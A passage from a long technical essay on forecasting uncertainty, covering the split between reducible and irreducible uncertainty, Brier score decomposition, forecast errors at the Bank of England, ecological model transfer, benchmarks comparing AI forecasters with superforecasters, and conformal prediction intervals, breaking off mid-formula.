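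The Beta example gives a shorter reason for pessimism. A forecaster who believes Beta(30, 20) and one who believes Beta(3, 2) both expect a yes 60% of the time, so any report with the best expected score for one also has the best expected score for the other. No score based on single outcomes can therefore give both forecasters a reason to report their own beliefs. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about this kind of uncertainty needs a prior, an initial assumption about which probabilities are plausible. The prior then affects how much uncertainty the model reports.

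### Two labels for every X-ray

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues use repeated outcomes to make this distinction testable. In their example, a model looks at X-rays and gives a large group of scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are yes in both situations. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree half the time in the first situation and never in the second.

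A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all the cases to which it assigns the same distribution over probabilities, the true probabilities follow that distribution. The model's estimate of irreducible uncertainty then equals the true irreducible uncertainty averaged over those cases. The proof of this result makes no assumptions about how the world generates the data, which is unusual in this field. Bayesian methods, for instance, typically offer guarantees only if the true process is among the models considered.

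Nobody observes true probabilities, so the method estimates them from several labels per case. With k labels per case, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but the number of cases needed grows exponentially with k. Two labels are enough for the variance-based split, because the average of p(1 − p) is half the rate at which two outcomes disagree. If pairs disagree 40% of the time and the mean is 0.6, the irreducible part is 0.20 out of a total of 0.24. The remaining 0.04 is the variance of Beta(3, 2). *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies this two-label case, using models that report only a mean and a variance.

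The X-ray example makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the second label is another doctor's opinion rather than a second observed outcome. Two doctors with the same training might agree that a bone needs a cast when it would have healed without one.

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion that needs only one outcome per case. Among cases to which a model assigns the same distribution, the event's frequency must match the distribution's mean. Hoarau proves that if a model meets this criterion, the spread of its distributions carries no information about the outcome beyond the mean. But the criterion can't verify the size of the spread. A model would pass whether it assigned Beta(3, 2) or Beta(30, 20) to a group of events that happen 60% of the time.

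### An economy that runs once

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues acknowledge an inherent limitation of the task, which is that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, occur only once. Ecosystems and economies have the same problem. A recession either happens next year or doesn't, and no one can rerun the year from the same starting point. A simulation can be rerun, but the variation between runs depends on the simulation's own equations.

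Most learning methods rely on similar cases. As Bengs and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper, the training data typically contain at most one outcome for any exact set of inputs, so these methods have to assume that the outcomes of similar cases are informative too.

Pairing similar cases can bias the split between irreducible and learnable uncertainty in either direction. Suppose researchers treat two lakes as repeats of one case, but the lakes differ in some way that nobody measured. Their outcomes will disagree more often than those of true repeats, and the method will classify as irreducible some disagreement that a survey could have explained. If a heatwave hits both lakes, their outcomes will agree more often, and the method will classify as learnable some variation that was due to chance. Both problems are likely in ecological and economic data, and it is hard to know which is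 larger.

Disagreement among human forecasters is another possible substitute. Dai and colleagues use it in their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that adjusts the forecasts of a larger one. It reads a question and the larger model's probability, then outputs a mixture of five Beta distributions. The mean is the new forecast, and the variance is the estimate of reducible uncertainty. Training pulls the mean towards the outcome and the shape towards the spread of human forecasts on the same question.

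Dai and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew the true distribution. When it was Beta(50, 10), a model trained only on single outcomes learned roughly Beta(1.4, 0.4), which has about the right mean but far too much spread. Adding simulated human forecasts changed the learned distribution to Beta(44.8, 9.1). But the simulated forecasters drew their answers from the true distribution, so this experiment assumes, rather than tests, that human disagreement has the right spread.

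The real data were 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Polymarket, where they trade on outcomes. The 1,614 test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. The main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). For forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the calibrator improved the score from 0.146 to 0.125. It reached 0.128 when trained without the human forecasts, and a standard recalibration method reached 0.129. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary recalibration, and little from the information about human disagreement.

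83% of the test questions resolved to "no", so a forecaster who always gave a 17% chance of "yes" would have scored about 0.141. The larger model's original forecasts scored slightly worse. The human crowd scored 0.061, but it could follow the news, while the calibrator relied on what it had already learned.

The calibrator's variance was also a better guide to its forecasting errors than the larger models' stated confidence. This helps in deciding which forecasts to double-check, but it doesn't show that the variance measures reducible uncertainty. Forecasts near 50% have the largest expected Brier scores even when perfectly calibrated, and Beta distributions centred near 50% also tend to have the largest variances. Variance and expected error would therefore rise together even if the variance added no information beyond the mean. A stronger test would compare forecasts with the same mean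 but different variances, ideally to see which change more when new information arrives.

The human signal is also ambiguous. About 63% of the questions came from Polymarket, which has no individual forecasts, so Dai and colleagues used the range of market prices over time. But news can move prices even if everyone agrees at each moment. On Metaculus, forecasters who read the same articles may agree closely without knowing much, and the same can happen on expert panels. The questions were mostly about politics and economics, and the researchers excluded Polymarket's weather questions, so there is little evidence yet that the method would work for a fish stock.

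### Probing language models

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers can study their uncertainty at each step. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate uncertainty that more training could remove from uncertainty that it could not. A model that is unsure of the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and no amount of training would narrow them to one.

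The researchers had no true probabilities to compare with, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. When the small model, LLaMA 7B, was unsure of a token, they classed its uncertainty as reducible if the much larger LLaMA 65B was confident, and as approximately irreducible if LLaMA 65B was also unsure. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict a token's class without running the large model. Because the two models' uncertainties are strongly correlated, they trained separate probes, each on tokens about which the small model was almost equally unsure.

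Given one token of each class from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, the probes ranked the pair correctly more than 90% of the time. Probes trained on Wikipedia were still correct more than 80% of the time on computer code. The main test excluded borderline tokens, which made it easier, but also some simple cues, which made it harder.

These results show that a small model's activations contain information about what a larger model can predict. They don't show that anything is unknowable, because the method counts whatever the larger model hasn't learned as irreducible, as Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues recognise. In economics, for example, every available model may give uncertain forecasts of next year's inflation because nobody has collected some crucial data, and comparing small models with large ones wouldn't reveal that this was the cause.

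Later tests of other methods have been less encouraging. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty estimates for language models work best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. When a question had several correct answers, the estimates rose even for correct responses. When a question was ambiguous, they stayed too low because models chose one interpretation and answered it confidently. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites work from 2025 in which existing estimators did little better than random guessing when irreducible uncertainty was substantial. Forecasts of complex adaptive systems almost always involve both missing knowledge and irreducible uncertainty.

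### "Aleatoric" with other meanings

Some recent papers on language models use "aleatoric" for ambiguity in a question, which the person asking can usually remove. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to questions such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", where the person can name the sport. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) applies it to vague medical questions. No such clarification can remove the uncertainty about how many young fish will survive next winter.

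Nahum and colleagues also show that it is hard to keep a model's ignorance from distorting such estimates. The usual approach generates several clarified versions of a question and checks whether the answers differ. A model that knows little may give the same guess for every version, which hides real ambiguity, or answer equivalent versions differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Their alternative counts the distinct interpretations and ignores the answers. It needed less computation, but it ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one only about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best answer-based method and 50% for chance.

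*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses "epistemic" for how much answers change when someone rephrases the question, and "aleatoric" for the variation that remains when the wording is fixed. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) define aleatoric errors as wrong answers given with a confidence of at most 0.5. They had another language model sort the errors by the wording of the reasoning. After they trained a model to state its confidence more accurately, the share of errors in this category rose from 7.6% to 65.1%. The test questions were factual ones with known answers, so the increase had nothing to do with irreducible uncertainty. The model had improved by hedging more often when it was wrong.

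### Scoring "between 20% and 60%"

An adviser who can't defend a single probability might prefer to give a range, such as "between 20% and 60%". Researchers call this an imprecise forecast, and it is harder to reward than a single number. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that only a score that ignores the report can guarantee that an honest range does at least as well, on average, as any other report, whichever probability in the range is the true one. Such a score gives the adviser no reason to be honest.

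Suppose one forecaster believes the probability of a yes-or-no event is between 20% and 60%, and another believes it is between 30% and 70%. Both consider 40% possible. If 40% is the true probability, the first must expect to score at least as well by reporting 20% to 60% as by reporting 30% to 70%, and the second must expect the reverse, so the two reports have the same expected score. The same reasoning applies at 50%. A report's expected score is a straight line when plotted against the true probability, and two straight lines that meet at two points are the same line. The two reports therefore earn the same score whether or not the event happens. A chain of overlapping ranges connects any range to any other, so every range earns the same score.

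Singh and colleagues cite earlier work, going back to 2012, that found similar limits. For example, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler showed that scores for ranges can reward false precision.

In the proposed solution, the person using the forecast tells the forecaster how they will turn the range into a decision, for example by averaging its two ends or by preparing for the worst, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. A fixed rule still isn't enough. If the forecaster knows that the decision-maker will take a plain average, reporting 40% leads to the same decision as reporting 20% to 60%, so the forecaster has no reason to give the range.

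The decision-maker therefore announces only that the weights on the two ends will be random, and draws them after receiving the report. If the draw puts 90% of the weight on the upper end, reporting the range leads to a decision based on 56%, while reporting only 40% still leads to a decision based on 40%. A forecaster that judges its own prospects by the same weights now does best by reporting the true range. This works only if the forecaster adopts the decision-maker's weights and every probability has a unique best action, and both conditions are hard to meet outside a mathematical model.

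Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work. For now, developers can train a model to give honest probabilities by scoring it against single outcomes, but that scoring alone does not reward honest probability ranges. If a language model answers "between 20% and 60%", the width of that range might come from imitating human writing or from a penalty weight that an engineer chose.

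An adviser can instead give one probability, which others can check against the record, and explain separately why it might change. For example, it could report that three models gave 20%, 35% and 60%, or that a survey due in March usually moves the estimate by ten points, and both statements can be checked. Ranges for a measurable quantity, such as tonnes of fish, can be checked directly because the outcome falls either inside or outside the range.

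## Calibrated probabilities when the system changes

When an economy or an animal community starts to behave differently, forecasts about it can lose their calibration and get worse in other ways.

### Taking the Brier score apart

In symbols, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

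q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the forecaster does best by stating q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Nobody observes q, but with many forecasts it is possible to group them by stated probability and count how often the events in each group happened. Call that frequency f, and call the frequency across all the forecasts, the base rate, b. Then

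Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is confusingly called reliability, even though it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and grows as calibration gets worse. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The third, base-rate uncertainty, is the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate.

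Suppose half the forecasts are 10% and half are 50%, and the events happen at exactly those rates, so the base rate is 30%. Then conditions change, and the events forecast at 10% happen 30% of the time, while those forecast at 50% still happen half the time.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.24 |
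| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The forecaster now does no better than someone who forecasts 50% for every event. But miscalibration accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.08 increase in the score. Another 0.03 comes from lost resolution, because the two groups of events have become more alike. The remaining 0.03 comes from the base rate moving closer to 50%. Even if the forecaster immediately learned to say 30% instead of 10%, the score would improve only to 0.23.

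Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Before the change, someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would not have shown which events were more likely. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore describes the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while still being calibrated. It lists calibration under distribution shift among the needs that current systems do not yet meet.

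### The base rate is not the floor

Although b(1 − b) is usually called "uncertainty", it includes uncertainty that a forecaster can remove. In the example, the forecaster scored 0.17 when this base-rate term was 0.21.

The irreducible floor is the score of the best possible forecaster. It equals the average of q(1 − q), where q now means each event's probability given everything that could be known in time. The variance-based split described earlier is meant to estimate the same quantity. Suppose that, before the change, a new measurement could show that half of the "50%" events really had a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance. A forecaster with that measurement would score 0.09 overall, but the base rate would still be 30% and the base-rate term 0.21.

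The floor of 0.09 can't be calculated from the old forecasts, because the record doesn't include a measurement that nobody made. Likewise, 0.23 is the floor after the change only if all the "10%" events became equally more likely. If half of them stayed at 10% and the other half rose to 50%, someone who could tell the two groups apart would score 0.21.

### Correcting forecasts with past outcomes

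Recalibration means adjusting new forecasts based on how earlier ones turned out. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each probability to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by one number, adds another, and converts back. Both numbers are chosen to fit past forecasts to past outcomes. A multiplier below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%, and the added constant shifts all forecasts up or down. As long as the multiplier is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so the method can improve reliability but not resolution.

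A single calibration correction may not suit every kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes BLF, an AI forecasting system that fits a separate constant for each source of questions, because a single correction tended to pull good extreme forecasts towards the middle. Recalibration made no significant difference to the full system, but it helped a simpler version that had no search or tools and relied too heavily on unsuitable base rates.

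All of this assumes that the relation between stated and actual frequencies will last. In the example, a forecaster who learns to replace 10% forecasts with 30% improves the score from 0.25 to 0.23. If conditions then revert, the corrected forecasts score 0.19, which is worse than the 0.17 the original ones would have scored.

Noticing the change also takes time. When twenty events are each given a 10% chance, five or more will happen about 4% of the time if the forecasts are calibrated, but about 76% of the time if the true rate is 30%. Twenty forecasts are therefore roughly enough to justify an alarm. A weather service might collect them in a month, but someone who makes one such forecast a year needs two decades, and by then the system may have changed again. Some methods, including certain ones for constructing prediction intervals, respond faster by giving more weight to recent errors,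 but they also raise more false alarms.

### The same error twice at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) contains an unusually clear example of this problem, though the Bank doesn't present it as one. The Bank evaluated point forecasts, so the figures measure the size and direction of errors, not the calibration of probabilities. But correcting a persistent error in one direction raises the same problem as correcting miscalibrated probabilities.

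In the 2015–19 sample, two-year forecasts of wage growth and the unemployment rate were each too high by 0.8 percentage points on average. A statistician who trusted that record would have subtracted 0.8 percentage points from both.

Forecasts made from 2022 onwards still overestimated unemployment by an average of 0.5 points, so the correction would have reduced the average error to 0.3 points in the other direction. But wage growth averaged 3.1 points above the forecasts, so subtracting 0.8 would have raised the average error to 3.9. The two earlier averages don't indicate which correction would help. The later averages are based on only about seven quarterly forecasts covering overlapping periods, so their exact size means little, but the wage error is far too large to be explained by rounding.

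Inflation forecasts also got worse without much warning. The typical error one year ahead (root mean squared error) was 0.6 percentage points in the 2015–19 sample and 3.7 points in the later one. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0%. It reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. When staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, about half of the gap disappeared. Other global factors account for most of the rest of the peak, but the shocks don't fully explain why inflation then stayed high for so long.

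The Bank's forecasts were apparently not unusually bad. Over 2015–25, one-year inflation errors were about as large as the Bank's or up to 20% larger for a simple statistical model, a larger one with many variables, the Bank's own economic model without staff judgement, and the average outside forecaster. The Bank concludes that much of the deterioration came from a more volatile economy. That seems right but may be incomplete, because models fitted to the same calm years could all have missed the same thing.

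Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, attribute the forecasting errors partly to slow reactions. They show that a run of large and growing one-step-ahead errors, all in the same direction, contained the information needed to estimate the new trend. Forecasters could therefore have recognised the shock sooner, even if nobody could have foreseen it. But the argument covers a single episode in which the errors did signal a break, and a rule that reacts to a few errors in a row will sometimes react to noise. The Bank has begun to supplement its central forecast with scenarios.

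### Pocket mice without their competitor

An economy changes in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a forecast failed. Ecologists at a long-running experiment in the Arizona desert can change which rodents are present without changing the weather. They fence plots of 50 by 50 metres and cut gates that are either large enough for all the local rodents or too small for kangaroo rats, which dominate the competition for seeds.

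In *Transferability of ecological forecasting models to novel biotic conditions*, Dumandan, Simonis and colleagues used the monthly trapping records to test forecasts for two smaller species. Their model predicted each month's count from the previous month's count, the count a year earlier, temperature and rainfall. They fitted it to five years of data from one kind of plot, then forecast the next year in both kinds. When they applied the model to the other kind of plot, they started it from the correct current counts for those plots, so only its learned relationships came from the original kind. They repeated this from more than 40 starting dates for each species.

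Transfer made almost no difference for the desert pocket mouse. For Bailey's pocket mouse, the transferred models gave worse point forecasts in both directions, and they deteriorated faster as the forecasts reached further ahead. One month ahead, the forecasts depended mostly on the latest count, so the faulty relationships had little effect, but by six and twelve months they had begun to make the forecasts noticeably worse.

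It would have been hard to guess which species' model would transfer poorly, because Bailey's pocket mouse and the desert pocket mouse both become more common when kangaroo rats disappear. The researchers suggest that Bailey's pocket mouse then becomes the dominant competitor and responds more directly to weather and food, while the desert pocket mouse still faces a stronger competitor. They expect that models of several interacting species might transfer better because they could account for the absence of kangaroo rats.

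Some uncertainty estimates held up even when the point forecasts got worse. Dumandan and colleagues also used a version of the Brier score adapted to counts, which rewards a model for being less confident when it is less accurate. When they moved the Bailey's model from plots without kangaroo rats to plots with them, its point forecasts got worse but its Brier score often barely changed. Its training data came from populations that varied more, so its forecasts were wider. In the other direction, the Brier score clearly got worse. A model trained only on a stable system is likely to be overconfident in a more variable one, which is roughly what happened with inflation.

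### AI systems against the superforecasters of 2024

None of these forecasts came from a language model. The main public comparison of AI systems with top human forecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half the questions in each round come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and the other half from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The AI systems are compared with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

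In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. The one-sided p-value for its overall difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, and the values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results show no clear difference, but they don't show that none exists. The Institute called them more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

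Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and updated little, although superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. It also objected that AI systems might be copying market prices, which participants see for each market question. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

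*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, tested the second objection. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price on an uncorrected test.

The count of 442 is somewhat harsh. According to Dominus, the scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due, but participants were shown the price from ten days earlier. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.077 for the newer one, so a system that copied the price it was shown would also have appeared to lose. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying. That is a poor result for most AI systems, but it doesn't undermine parity, because the superforecasters saw the prices too.

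Dominus also explains a confusing shift in the published scores. The benchmark reports a Brier Index, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions, with 80.3 to the nearest AI system's 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi, 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their score fell because the index is scaled to the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder.

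Accuracy without a market price matters a great deal for an adviser on ecosystems, since few people bet on quantities such as the oxygen content of a lake. Dominus reports that the benchmark's baseline models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always forecasting 50%. More elaborate systems do much better. In a test on past questions, Murphy's BLF scored 77.1 on market questions with web search but no price, against 81.5 for the price alone. With the price and recalibration it scored 85.2, and was the only system in that comparison to beat the price significantly. BLF therefore adds information to a market forecast but isn't accurate enough to replace it.

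A live contest avoids much of the problem with old human forecasts. Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the spring round, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The last gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

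Rough parity on questions of this kind is the best reading of the benchmark and the live contest together. Some sceptics now accept it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best humans, having argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete, though de Neufville also works with an AI forecasting company. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

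### Learning from outcomes that are partly luck

Developers can train a language model to forecast by asking it for the probabilities of events that happened after its training data ended. A proper scoring rule then computes a reward from each probability and the outcome. Averaged over many questions, the reward favours true probabilities, but on a single question a worse forecast can get a higher reward by luck. If an event has a 30% chance, then seven times out of ten a forecast of 0% will get a higher reward than the correct forecast of 30%.

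Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how this noise affects training, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model was rewarded for getting close to the right answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for getting close to 100 if the draw was yes and close to 0 if it was no. A third was rewarded only for using the right format. The first copy got about 75% of the problems right and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged about 65% over repeated runs, so the noisy feedback was, if anything, worse than no feedback on the answers.

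Training on real resolved questions went no better, as the models predicted 50% for everything. Levy then used current market prices as the targets, which removed most of the luck. After training on 512 questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Levy also measured success by closeness to the market. A model trained this way imitates the market, including its mistakes, and the method can't be used where no market exists.

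In October 2026 Levy added a note saying that a detail of the training had weakened the results based on outcomes. The method has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. This division causes problems when outcomes are random.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model answers 5% once and 15% once. If the event doesn't happen, the 5% answer has the better Brier score, by 0.02. If it does happen, the 15% answer is better by 0.18. The first case is nine times as common, so the two answers score equally on average, as they should when both are equally far from 10%. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes the two gaps the same size. The 5% answer then scores better on average because it is better nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards 0%. This could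 explain the poor arithmetic results, because it favours answers near 0% and 100% over the correct ones. It explains less well why a model would always give 50%, so noise may have been the main problem there.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, left out that division and used much more data, about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They also avoided yes-or-no questions, where bad reasoning still leads to the right answer half the time. Their model had to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state the probability that the answer was right.

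A Brier-style reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. If the model's best guess has a chance r of being right, its expected reward is at most r², so a guess with a 5% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.0025, almost the same as declining to guess. Chandak and colleagues added a plain reward for correct answers, which raises the expected reward for the same guess by about 0.05. This extra reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025. Models can therefore learn from noisy outcomes, but they need many resolved questions, and very few long-term questions about ecosystems and economies have been resolved.

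### From many short questions to one long one

Suppose an AI system has a good record on a thousand questions that resolved within a few months, and someone asks it whether a fishery will collapse within fifteen years. That record justifies some trust in its answer, because it shows that the system weighs evidence sensibly and doesn't habitually exaggerate. A system that failed at this would deserve little trust on the longer question.

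But a forecaster can do well on short-range questions with a poor understanding of the system, and the weakness shows only in longer forecasts. The transferred models for Bailey's pocket mouse did tolerably one month ahead because next month usually resembles this month. Many of the questions in these contests are also close to settled. By Dominus's count, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100.

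A thousand questions can also provide much less evidence than expected if they all resolved during a calm period. They test the forecaster under only one set of conditions, and a single shock could make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. The Bank of England's twenty quarterly forecasts from 2015–19 had this weakness because they were all made when inflation was low.

More direct evidence on long-range questions will be slow to arrive. The 2008 financial crisis can't be used to test a language model's foresight, because the model's training data covers it, and a fifteen-year question asked today takes fifteen years to resolve. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. In the meantime, developers could at least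 report calibration separately for each forecast horizon and for periods in which conditions changed.

An adviser can also include the possibility of change in the forecast. Suppose the record supports a 10% chance of an event, but there is a 20% chance that conditions will shift before the deadline and raise the event's probability to 30%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. Only the 10% comes from a record that others can check. The 20% and the 30% are judgements about a change that may never have happened before, and the adviser should give them separately so that people who know the system can dispute them.

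## Conformal prediction intervals and their guarantees

Conformal prediction sets the width of a prediction interval from a model's past errors. It works with any forecasting model, even one that gives only a single number, and it doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve. If past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability, the intervals provably contain the outcome at the stated rate. Ecosystems and economies often don't meet this condition, so researchers have spent years working out which guarantees still hold without it.

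### Nineteen past errors

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, the forecaster fits the model to one part of the past data and measures its errors on another. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. To apply them to the fish stock, scientists fit a model to the older records, then use it to forecast 19 later years that played no part in the fitting. They sort the 19 absolute errors, in tonnes, from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval they take the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 30,000 tonnes, the interval around this year's estimate of 120,000 tonnes runs from 90,000 to 150,000.

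The 20 is the number of past errors, 19, plus the new, still unknown one. If the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. If it is among them, it is at most 30,000 tonnes and the interval contains the outcome. The argument uses only ranks, so the shape of the error distribution doesn't matter.

The same arithmetic limits how high the stated rate can go. A 95% interval uses the largest of the 19 recorded errors. A 96% interval would need a 20th error, since 20 × 0.96 = 19.2 and the method rounds up. There isn't one, so the method returns an unbounded interval, which is useless to the manager because it contains every possible stock.

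### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee holds on average over many imagined repetitions, each with a new set of past errors and a new year to forecast, so it does not apply to this year in particular.

One reason is that the 19 errors may be unrepresentative by chance. If the years are independent, the true coverage of an interval built this way averages 90% across records, but about one record in twelve gives an interval whose true coverage is below 80%. This happens less often with longer records.

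Intervals with 90% coverage overall can also have much lower coverage in some kinds of years. Suppose four years in five are cool and one in five is warm. Intervals that contain the outcome in every cool year and half of the warm ones have 90% coverage overall, but a manager who knows that a warm year is coming should trust the interval much less. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe these intervals as "personalized" or "individualized". Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful intervals with the stated coverage under every specific set of conditions.

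Forecasters can get a guarantee for groups chosen in advance, such as warm years, but they have to calibrate each group's intervals using only that group's errors. If only 4 of the 19 years were warm, the highest coverage rate that a finite interval can guarantee for warm years is 80%.

### Years in any order

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and future cases would not change their joint probability. Someone who saw all 20 errors in shuffled order could then do no better than chance at guessing which came last.

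Time series usually break this assumption, but some violations have little effect on coverage. In a fishery, for example, bad years may follow bad years because the same slow-growing generation of fish affects several forecasts. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated series in which neighbouring errors shared some of their randomness. The loss of coverage grew with the length of this overlap and shrank roughly in proportion to the number of past errors. They then proved similar limits on the loss for a broad class of series whose overall behaviour stays stable. A forecaster with thousands of hourly errors can therefore mostly ignore short-lived dependence, but one with 19 annual errors can't.

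A lasting change is much more serious. Stocker and colleagues describe a model of a website's daily visitors, with errors measured from January to November. On 1 December a viral video permanently triples the traffic, so the old errors are irrelevant and a longer record from before December would not help. They conclude that split conformal prediction is approximately valid for stable series with weak dependence, and that distribution shift is the real problem.

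### Weights for a known shift, bounds for an unknown one

If the forecaster knows how conditions have shifted, they can weight each past error by how common its conditions will be, divided by how common they were. Suppose one year in five used to be warm and one in two will be warm from now on. An error from a warm year should then count 2.5 times (50% divided by 20%), and one from a cool year 0.625 times (50% divided by 80%). The forecaster then adds up the weights, starting from the smallest error, and uses the error at which the sum reaches 90% of the total weight to set the interval.

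This correction increases the amount of data needed. If the record has 4 warm years and 15 cool ones, and the coming year is warm, the total weight is 21.9, including 2.5 for the coming year itself. The coming year makes up 11% of the total, which leaves 89% for the past errors. A 90% interval needs them to make up at least 90%, so the interval is unbounded.

According to *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), weighting also requires that the ratio between the new and old frequencies be known or very accurately estimated, and that outcomes depend on the measured conditions in the same way as before. If warm years now bring a new predator as well, the errors from earlier warm years are no longer a fair sample of the errors to expect now.

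Forecasters who don't know how conditions have shifted can still work out how much a shift of a given size could reduce coverage. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any single event. If that distance is 15 percentage points, a 90% interval still has at least 75% coverage. Barber and colleagues combined this idea with weights in 2023. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) summarises their result: the loss of coverage depends on the weighted average of the mismatches between past cases and the present one. Giving old years less weight therefore helps if they differ most from today.

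A cautious forecaster could also assume that the shift is at most 5 points and issue 95% intervals to guarantee 90% coverage. With 19 errors, a 95% interval uses the largest one. Guaranteeing 90% under any bigger shift would require an unbounded interval. One new year can't reveal the size of the shift, so the 5-point limit would be a judgement, and the forecaster should tell the manager so.

### Widening after a miss

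Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès, doesn't try to measure the shift. It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit, using the rule

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

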